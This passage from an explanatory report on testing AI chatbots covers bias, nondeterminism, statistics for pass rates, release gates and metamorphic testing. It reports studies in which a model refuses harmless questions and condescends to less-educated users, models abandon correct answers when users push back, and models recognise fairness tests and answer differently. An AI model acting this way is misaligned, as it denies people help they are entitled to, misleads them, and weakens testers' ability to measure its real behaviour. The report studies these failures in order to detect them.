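Much larger gaps appeared in an earlier experiment. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. There were 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, and the models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3 8B. The researchers also asked every question with no biography, for comparison. One of their tests varied schooling and country while keeping the rest of each biography very similar. It gave these percentages of correct answers:

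| Model and questions | No biography | US, more schooling | Iran, more schooling | US, less schooling | Iran, less schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
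| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude's science score fell by 26 points for the Iranian user with less schooling, but by less than one point for the Iranian user with more. A tester who varied only the country or only the schooling would have missed most of this gap. GPT-4's score hardly changed, though in another experiment it did significantly worse on questions about misconceptions for users with less education. Llama 3's science score fell with every biography, even the educated American's, so much of its loss probably came from the added text rather than the kind of person described.

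Part of Claude's loss came from refusals. Across the experiments, it declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.61% of questions without a biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users and less than 1% of those to highly educated users. One question asked which bombs release a larger share of their energy as heat. Without a biography, Claude correctly answered "nuclear". When the user was a villager from Russia with little schooling, it declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. A reviewer who saw only that refusal might have considered it appropriately cautious.

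Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. In one, "Alexei" writes in broken English about his village, his fishing and his old car. Few people introduce themselves like this before asking a science question, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have stored as much about its user. The models tested are from 2024, and later studies can't show whether this particular gap has closed because they used different designs.

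Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied less fluent English without describing the user. They took requests people had made to chatbots in Chinese, mostly for writing help, and had a model translate each one into English at different levels of skill. One low-level version begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". They gave 5,000 prompt variants to 34 open-weight models. Another language model graded the replies from 1 to 5, using a good translation of the original request as a guide to what the user wanted.

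The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but their replies to weaker prompts were worse. The researchers scored each prompt from 1 to 4 for content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). Each point lower on one of these measures was associated with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points lower out of 5. These differences are small, but if they combine as in the researchers' statistical model, a prompt three points lower on all four measures would get a reply that scored roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points lower. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

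Some of the loss may come from unclear requests and not from poor English. For the lowest content level, Zhou and colleagues told the translating model to make the ideas vague or off-topic, and content was one of the two measures with the strongest effect. People who compared 100 translations with the originals rated them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, so some of it was lost. In a second analysis, of paired requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse replies. The grader's scores also correlated only moderately with human scores (0.55). The study gives good evidence that a clumsily written request gets a worse first reply, but it tested imitations of one group's English, and real users can ask again after a poor reply.

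### Identical patients

Swap tests suit medicine because researchers can keep the symptoms the same and change only the patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases. Each case came with 32 different patient descriptions and the same clinical details, and the models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for others. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither the clinical details nor medical guidelines justified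 them.

The gaps also vary with the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, more often suggested transferring uninsured patients and rated women's need for pain medication lower.

More recent work on pain found much less. American doctors have long given less pain treatment to patients from ethnic minorities. Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. They used 17 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and ran several with different settings, for a total of 24 configurations. The main set of cases consisted of 50 clinician-written descriptions of patients in pain. Each patient was presented as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian and as a man or a woman, sometimes with an explicit label and sometimes only through a name. The model had to rate the pain from 0 to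 10 and decide whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose.

Of 1,386 comparisons with a White man, none remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, chance alone would make about 69 appear significant. Average pain ratings differed by less than one point for every group, and nearly always by less than a quarter of a point on the clinician's cases. The differences that survived a milder correction within one model favoured Black patients.

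The choice of model affected the dose far more than the patient's identity did. The White man received the high dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. A hospital that tested only for racial bias could approve both configurations, even though nearly every patient's treatment would depend on which one it used.

The result for opioids is less reassuring than the one for pain ratings. In an earlier part of the study, with four models and six cases, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. The study also covered only race and sex, so it doesn't contradict what Omar and colleagues found about homelessness, income and sexual orientation.

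### Identical applicants

In hiring, the direction of the bias seems to have changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent paired résumés to 14 models, with 24,024 paired job postings per model. Bias against names common among Black Americans changed between the 2023 and 2024 models to bias in their favour, of 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. The paper suggests changes in post-training as a likely cause. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) found a similar bias when people ask a model to choose a doctor. Names that suggested a woman or a Black, Hispanic or South Asian doctor had an advantage of one to three points over names that suggested a White man, worth about $7 to $14 in the price of a visit. The models never mentioned this in their explanations, so a tester could not have found it by reading them.

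*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) then tested whether the result depends on how the tester puts the question. It used 12 job applications, 12 loan applications and 12 emergency patients, each under 40 different names. Five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated them from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction. Job applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names, a tiny difference on a five-point scale.

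Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any measured effect of race. This unfairness doesn't depend on a candidate's group, so a test that only compared groups would miss it.

Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a gap that did not exist. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups had received different applications in this part of the experiment. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. The study is strongest on hiring. In lending and medical triage, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one reported in earlier work on charitable aid.

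### A pass with names, a fail with dialect

Most of these tests signal a person's group with a name or a label, but real users reveal it in other ways too. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals of race: a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation, and dialect. The study covered 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and the law, sent to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. In the dialect version, the user writes in African American English, for example that they "done had" a symptom.

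The researchers measured how each signal shifted a model's answers compared with giving no signal. When the same signal was used to indicate a Black or a White user, the two patterns of shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.98. When different signals indicated the same group, the correlation was only about 0.66. The shifts therefore depended more on how users revealed their race than on which race it was. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than White users with some signals and less favourable answers with others.

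Changing only the name usually produced little or no gap, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) examined clues to identity in users' writing and found that race, sex and age consistently affected answers on medicine, law, politics, government benefits and pay. Models recommended lower salaries for non-White applicants than for White ones, and higher salaries for women than for men. The benefits office should therefore test its chatbot with messages in the dialects and second-language English its claimants use, as well as with a list of names.

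A swap may also be so obvious that a model treats it as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a check for fairness or bias 89% of the time. The equal rankings reveal little about bias, because the models also ranked applications equal when they differed only in a hobby. The researchers got more useful rankings by also varying the quality of the applications and giving every group a balanced share of strong and weak ones.

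### How training can widen a gap

Demir and colleagues give one reason a model might learn to treat people differently without anyone intending it. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on conversations that mentioned no people, then continued its training with a reward model, a program that scores replies by how much people would probably like them. The replies became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew.

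The reward model was part of the cause. In 69.0% of comparisons, it scored the same reply higher when the prompt described a White person instead of a Black one, and in 73.8% when the prompt described a man instead of a woman. This difference alone would not have affected this kind of training, which compares replies only with others to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored a reply slightly higher if the model had written it for the group in the prompt, so training rewarded the model for writing differently for each group.

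The researchers tried four ways to reduce the effect, including one that rewards the model for writing equally good replies to both versions of a prompt. Each slowed the growth of the gap, but none kept it as small as it was before the reward training. The experiment used one small model and compared only Black with White and female with male, so the effect may be larger or smaller in commercial systems. A team that trains its own model on users' ratings should still measure the gaps between groups before and after training.

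### When should the answers differ?

Counterfactual fairness is the wrong standard when a person's identity should affect the answer. A woman and a man who ask which cancer screenings they are due for should get different replies, and a chatbot that gave both the same list would be wrong for one of them. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts by whether identity should change the answer. They decided that it should not in 1,737 pairs, such as those about cooking instructions, and that it should in 379, such as those about health risks that depend on sex. For the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, they accepted either kind of answer. A tester who demanded identical treatment everywhere would have marked correct replies as unfair in the 379 pairs where identity should matter, about one in seven of the total.

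People will disagree about some of these labels. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked models to write jokes in which one group makes fun of another. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by rich people about poor people 67.5 percentage points more often than jokes by poor people about rich people. This is a large bias under a strict swap test, and the researchers treat it as one because the model judges the speaker's identity instead of the request. Many comedians would consider the difference appropriate because they think mocking people with less power does more harm. The model's developer has to decide which rule the model should follow before anyone can test whether it does.

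The benefits office has easier decisions to make. A claimant's age can affect which benefits they may receive, but their name should not affect the appeal period or whether the chatbot mentions the free adviser. Language is harder to judge. Shorter sentences and plainer words may help someone who writes in halting English, and a test that required the same wording for everyone would discourage such replies. The tester could instead list what every claimant needs to know (the time limit, the form, the adviser) and check that the simpler reply includes all of it.

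## Why can the same system pass a test today and fail it tomorrow?

Suppose the benefits office writes a sound test of its chatbot. The office asks the chatbot how long a claimant has to appeal, and a caseworker checks that the reply gives 30 days and mentions the free adviser. The chatbot passes on Tuesday and fails on Wednesday, although nobody at the office has changed anything. When this happens with conventional software, programmers call the test flaky and often find that it is badly written, but a language model can pass and then fail a test that has nothing wrong with it.

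*Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (Firesmith and Binder, 2016) warned that developers often can't control a program's inputs or rely on it to behave the same way each time, so a repeated test may give a different result. Many developers assume otherwise. The paper, which had systems such as multicore processors and self-driving vehicles in view, described the resulting faults as rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce. A chatbot's test results can vary for several more reasons.

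### Words picked at random

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software running it then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "You have", the model gives the correct token, "30", a probability of 90% and "90" a probability of 10%. About one reply in ten will be wrong, even if every claimant types the same question.

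A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, or 98.8% and 1.2% after rescaling. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token. An operator can often set the temperature to 0, or keep some randomness but fix the seed so that the computer repeats the same random choices.

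### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

Language models often give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should make the replies identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

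The differences start with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The software splits up the additions differently for different batch sizes, so the reply a claimant gets can depend on how busy the service is. The effect is usually too small to notice. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice.

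*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a near tie. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The study tested four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the models always picking the most likely token. The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on the AIME'24 mathematics test, or about three of the test's 30 problems. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Models that reason at length before answering varied more than the others, because small errors have more time to build up.

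Yuan and colleagues partly attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of the processor's parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result every time. It argues that a typical model's calculations repeat exactly if the batch is the same. If so, an operator can get repeatable results without controlling the timing of threads, as long as the software adds numbers in the same order for every batch size.

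The company wrote such software, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. The software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. Yuan and colleagues instead recommend calculating with more digits, which reduced the 9.15-point variation to zero. Both remedies require control of the machines that run the model. A fixed seed is not a substitute because it controls random sampling but not rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

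New hardware, drivers or software libraries can also change the rounding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

### What came earlier in the conversation

Two users who type the same question may give the model different inputs, because the model also receives the earlier conversation and, in some chatbots, stored notes about the user. A test that opens a new conversation each time covers only the model's first replies.

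Researchers at the University of Arizona studied what happens when a mistaken user persists. University of Arizona News' *Study*, a September 2026 press release, summarises their paper in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers held long conversations with seven models, repeating false statements or arguing more and more forcefully. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. All seven were more easily misled on obscure topics.

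Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it, then accepted it again in the same conversation. Cardiologist Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, calls this "reverberation" and warns that a doctor's decision could depend on when the doctor asked. A test result could also depend on when the tester asked, if the tester checks only one reply.

Four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. A tester should therefore include both users who are right and users who are wrong. A chatbot that never changed its answer would resist every false claim but also ignore a claimant who correctly pointed out that the appeal period had changed.

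DeepSeek-R1's ranking as the most persuadable model is doubtful, because it is mostly due to sarcastic answers that the researchers could not reliably interpret. All seven models are also old by now. But the weakness persists, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). In the research it describes, backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models eventually abandoned accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. This does not establish how often models give in during ordinary use.

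### New models and new facts

A supplier can replace or adjust a model without telling its customers. Even an announced update can change behaviour that nobody thought to test, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o did. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a supplier has switched to a cheaper or less precise version, but it relies on outputs normally repeating exactly. Some suppliers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which protects the office until the supplier retires that version.

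The world can also change while the model stays the same. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, set up a benchmark that can detect this. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers, using five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

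Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. An answer that gives England's rules can be wrong for a user in Scotland, so the tester has to specify where the user lives as well as the date. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

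Asking the questions every day is the main strength of this design, because results from a single day could have been unusually good or bad. The benchmark has only 22 annotated questions, most of them about British public life, so it is more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for measuring how often chatbots are wrong.

### What an operator can switch off

How much of this variation the benefits office can remove depends partly on whether it rents its chatbot or runs the model on its own machines.

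| Source of variation | Rented model | Model on the office's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Yes, if the supplier offers temperature or seed settings | Yes |
| Rounding | Usually no | Yes, but replies are slower |
| Conversation history and memory | Memory, often; history, only by starting a new conversation | The same |
| Model updates | Only while the supplier keeps a fixed version available | Yes, by keeping the same files |
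| Changing facts | No | No |

Switching off variation helps a programmer find a fault, because they can reproduce a bad reply and check whether a repair has worked. But it doesn't make the replies more accurate. Suppose the correct answer is "30", and the model gives "90" a probability of 60% and "30" a probability of 40%. At temperature 0 it always answers "90", so it is wrong every time instead of 60% of the time. A claimant who words the question slightly differently may still get another answer.

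If a team tests its chatbot at temperature 0 but runs it live at 0.7, the team has tested a different system from the one its claimants use. Yuan and colleagues advise researchers with enough resources to keep the randomness, run the test many times, and report the average with error bars.

### One green run

Programmers call a test run green if every test in it passes. Suppose the office has 200 tests and its chatbot passes each of them 98% of the time. The chance of a green run is

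0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 2%. An average run would have four failures, often in different tests each time. For 95% of runs to be green, the chatbot would have to pass each test about 99.97% of the time.

This assumes that the tests fail independently. If one outdated leaflet causes thirty tests to fail together, runs with no failures and runs with dozens of failures will both be more common at the same average pass rate.

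Teams that see tests fail every day are tempted to rerun them until they pass. But a chatbot that gets an answer right only half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A single pass is also weak evidence of reliability, because a chatbot that gives the wrong appeal period in one in five replies will pass a single test 80% of the time.

The office can instead repeat the test and report the pass rate, the share of runs in which the reply meets the criterion. Because a sample can be lucky or unlucky, it should add a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the office repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true rate. A common formula, the Wilson interval, works well even for pass rates near 100%:

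(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed pass rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Runs | Passes | Pass rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | 94% | 83.8% to 97.9% |
| 500 | 470 | 94% | 91.6% to 95.8% |
| 5,000 | 4,700 | 94% | 93.3% to 94.6% |

If the office requires a true pass rate of at least 90%, then 470 passes out of 500 are enough to show that the system meets this requirement, but 47 out of 50 are not. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many runs.

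### How many runs are enough?

For serious errors, the office may want to see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For 300 runs,

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so 300 runs without a failure still leave a possible failure rate of up to about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, the office would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. This is why Firesmith and Binder recommended very large numbers of simulations for finding rare events, and gave the example of Google, which was then simulating 3 million miles of self-driving a day.

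A team can allow one failure if it decides to do so in advance, but it then needs about 473 runs, instead of 300, to support the same 1% limit. If it instead keeps adding runs until the result looks good enough, it will accept bad systems more often than the 5% figure implies.

Comparing two error rates takes many more cases than testers might expect. Suppose the old chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and the office wants to know whether a new version has got worse. The usual approximation for the number of cases needed for each version is

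*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the two versions are equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test will detect a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. For error rates of 5% and 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,055 cases per version.

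| Error rates to tell apart | Cases needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 5% and 8% | About 1,055 |
| 5% and 6% | About 8,150 |

The same numbers apply when the office compares two groups of users, so the office can easily miss a three-point gap between them in a test of a few hundred replies. If both versions answer the same questions, the office can compare them question by question, which usually takes fewer cases.

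### Three hundred runs of what?

These calculations assume that each run is independent, that the failure rate stays the same during the test, that the replies are graded correctly, and that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter.

The first assumption often fails because a team repeats a small set of questions. If the office asks one question 300 times, it learns only how reliable the chatbot is on that question. If it asks 30 questions ten times each, the replies to the same question will tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of replies by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between replies to the same question. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 replies give only about as much information as 55 independent ones. Asking 300 different questions once each therefore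 gives a better estimate of the overall error rate. Repeats are useful for the few questions where an error does most harm.

A large sample can't correct for unrealistic questions. Suppose the office's testers write 300 clear questions and the chatbot gets them all right, which suggests an error rate below 1%. But 20% of real messages contain spelling mistakes or two questions at once, and the chatbot gets 10% of those wrong. These messages alone bring the real error rate to at least 2% (0.2 × 10%), double the 1% limit suggested by the test. Testing another 3,000 clear questions would make the office more confident in the wrong figure.

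The Open Data Institute tested 11 models on a benchmark it built of more than 22,000 questions and answers about British public services. It found high variance and "long tails", which it considers a threat to public trust. The questions are synthetic, generated from pages on the government's website, so they may be clearer than what people actually type.

Testers can fix this by drawing a random sample from real conversations, with names and other private details removed, and including each type of message in its real proportion. An office with a new chatbot has no such conversations yet. It could start with emails and telephone enquiries, but people may write to a chatbot differently.

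### Rules for deciding on a release

The office can use pass rates and confidence intervals to set a release rule. If it required a 90% pass rate, for example, it would release the new version if the whole confidence interval was above 90%, reject it if the whole interval was below 90%, and otherwise investigate or run a larger test. It should set separate limits for serious errors, such as wrong deadlines. For some failures, such as revealing another claimant's medical records, a single case should stop a release.

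*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a similar release rule in use. The system was a marketing analysis assistant built from eight agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it had not yet gone to outside customers. Whenever developers merged new code into the main version, the gate ran a set of test questions through the assistant and calculated five measures.

| Measure | Required | Immediate rejection |
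|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | Below 56% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of the context | At least 90% | Below 63% |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Below 66.5% |
| Answers with a source, where one was needed | At least 80% | Below 56% |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrived | Under 15 seconds | No separate figure |

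A version that met all five requirements was marked "promote". If any measure fell below 70% of its requirement, the verdict was "rollback". Anything in between meant "hold", and the engineers had to investigate. After a hold or rollback, the team was supposed to add the failure to the question bank so that later versions would be tested on it too.

Over four weeks, the gate ran 38 times on more than 20 internal releases, while the main question bank grew from 59 to 133 tests. The decision was to promote the version in 36 runs, roll back in two, and hold in none. Both rollback decisions came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the answers that needed a source had one. Task success fell slightly over the four weeks but never went below 91.5%, and Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions. A typical run took just under seven minutes, and each extra test added about six seconds,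 so a team could run such a gate on every change.

These results are weaker evidence that the gate works than they appear. Maiorano reports that without the measure for sources, the gate would have promoted both bad versions, and so would ordinary automated tests. But the two versions were classified as severe failures because they scored low on that measure, so a gate without it was bound to miss them. The gate stopped nothing after the second run, so the study can't show whether it would have caught a fault introduced by a later change.

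The safety limits also look lenient. A version that failed 30% of its safety tests would get a "hold", the same verdict as one that narrowly missed the 95% requirement. The source measure checks whether a citation is present, not whether it supports the answer, so a citation to an outdated leaflet would count.

Maiorano's gate compares each score with its threshold without a confidence interval. A version that passed 107 of 133 tests would meet the 80% requirement, but the confidence interval for its true pass rate would run from 73% to 86%. In eight runs of 106 tests each, task success ranged from 91.5% to 100%. Changes to the assistant may explain some of that range, but chance alone would typically move such a score by about two points in either direction.

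To check the gate, two people read 60 of the assistant's replies without seeing the gate's verdicts. One agreed with the gate on 67% of the replies and the other on 63%. They disagreed partly because the gate had failed 16 replies for being slow, which nobody could tell from the text. More worryingly, a language model that also graded the replies rejected nine of the 40 that the gate had passed, for faults such as cut-off text and invented product features.

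Teams can reuse the idea, but they should not copy the published pseudocode exactly, because it treats a low number as bad for every measure. As written, it would reject a version for answering too quickly, although fast versions passed in the study's own results.

### After the release

Tests before release will always miss something, so a team can limit the damage by giving a new version to a small share of users first. If the results are good, the team increases the share in steps. Facebook released software to servers for its staff before releasing it to the public, according to a 2013 paper that Maiorano cites.

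A small first stage is safer but produces evidence more slowly. The benefits office receives 50,000 questions a year, or about 137 a day. If it sends 10% of them to the new version, it will take about 22 days to collect 300 replies, and 77 days to collect the 1,055 needed to tell a 5% error rate from 8%. An even split would collect the 1,055 in 15 days but expose five times as many claimants to the new version each day. A company with millions of users doesn't face this choice, because even 0.1% of its traffic provides thousands of replies.

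Monitoring has to continue after everyone has the new version, since models, documents and facts keep changing. The office could ask a fixed set of questions every day, as Full Fact does, and investigate when the number of wrong answers reaches a set limit. Suppose it asks 200 questions and normally gets six wrong answers (3%). With a limit of 14, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate rises to 8%, the alarm will go off on about three days out of four. Someone also has to keep the expected answers up to date.

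Fixed questions can't reveal new kinds of messages, so caseworkers should also read a random sample of real conversations. Complaints are a poor substitute because a claimant who believes the answer "90 days" has no reason to complain until the appeal fails.

The office also needs to decide in advance what will trigger a return to the previous version (a rollback) and who can order one at a weekend. It should save the model version, the standing instructions and the documents together, because any of them could have caused the fault. If the supplier has retired the old model, the office may have nothing to go back to and would have to switch the chatbot off and send claimants to caseworkers. A rollback also doesn't help people who have already received a wrong answer. If the chatbot told 40 claimants that they had 90 days when they had only 30, the office needs records good enough to find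 them before the 30 days run out.

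## Which tests can find errors when the right answer is unknown?

Measuring a pass rate requires a way to decide which replies pass, and nobody at the benefits office has time to read thousands of them. But even without knowing the right output, a tester may know how two of the program's outputs should be related.

Take a program that calculates sines to 100 digits. Few people could say what it should return for 1.234, but trigonometry guarantees that

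sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*

so the program must return the same value for 1.234 and for π − 1.234, apart from rounding. If the programmer has confused radians with degrees, the outputs will be about 0.022 and 0.033. The tester then knows that the program is faulty without looking up a single sine. A program that always returned twice the correct value would pass, though.

This is metamorphic testing, which identity-swap tests also use. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) because testers usually stopped investigating a test once it had passed. They proposed using the passed test to build new ones. For example, nobody can easily check that a program has found the shortest route between two points, A and B, in a large network. But the program must find the same distance from B to A as from A to B, unless something such as a one-way street can make the return journey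 longer. The distances from A to any stop on the route and from that stop to B must also add up to the total. Because some relations hold only in certain networks, a tester needs to know the subject to choose ones that are true.

In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *f* is the system, *x*₁ is the source input and *x*₂ is the follow-up input, which the tester makes by changing *x*₁. If the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ, the outputs must satisfy *R*ₒ. When a valid relation fails, at least one output is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

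### Three relations for the chatbot

The benefits office could start with these:

| Relation | Source message | Follow-up message | What the replies must have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | How long do I have to appeal? | What's the time limit for an appeal? | The same number of days |
| Irrelevant detail | How long do I have to appeal? | My neighbour has a new dog. How long do I have to appeal? | The same number of days |
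| Changed date | My decision is dated 1 February 2026. What is the last day to appeal? | My decision is dated 1 March 2026. What is the last day to appeal? | Last days that are 28 days apart, like the decisions |

The correct last days in the date test are 3 March and 31 March, which are 28 days apart. A chatbot that treats 30 days as a calendar month would answer 1 March and 1 April, which are 31 days apart, so it would fail. The tester can find this error without knowing how long the appeal period is.

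It is easy to get a relation slightly wrong. In this example, the office moves a last day that falls on a Sunday to Monday, so moving the decision date by five days, from 1 March to 6 March, moves the last day by six, from 31 March to 6 April. A test that required both dates to move equally would fail a correct chatbot. Moving the decision date by whole weeks, as in the table, avoids the problem because both last days fall on the same weekday.

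### Half a million tests

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tried the method on a large scale in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The models had to answer questions about a passage, judge whether one statement followed from another, rate how positive a text was, or name the relationship between two people or things.

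On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, and it ranged from 0% to 80% for individual relations. Some violations could have happened by chance, so the researchers reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these tests, 62% failed in most of the ten runs and 28% in all ten.

Some violations are not errors by the model. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that about 62% of 937 violations the researchers checked by hand were real faults. (The original paper gives the number checked as both 937 and 967.) The researchers took equal numbers of violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed counted as much as one that failed constantly. The share of real faults among all the violations could therefore be higher or lower than 62%.

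### When the test is wrong

The most common cause of false alarms was the step that changes the input. One test was meant to add a harmless spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?", but it turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Swapping in a synonym can also cause a false alarm, because changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may reasonably raise its rating.

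Comparing outputs caused other false alarms. The researchers used a program that scores how similar two texts are, and it sometimes scored two replies as different when both meant "unknown". A question may also have several right answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

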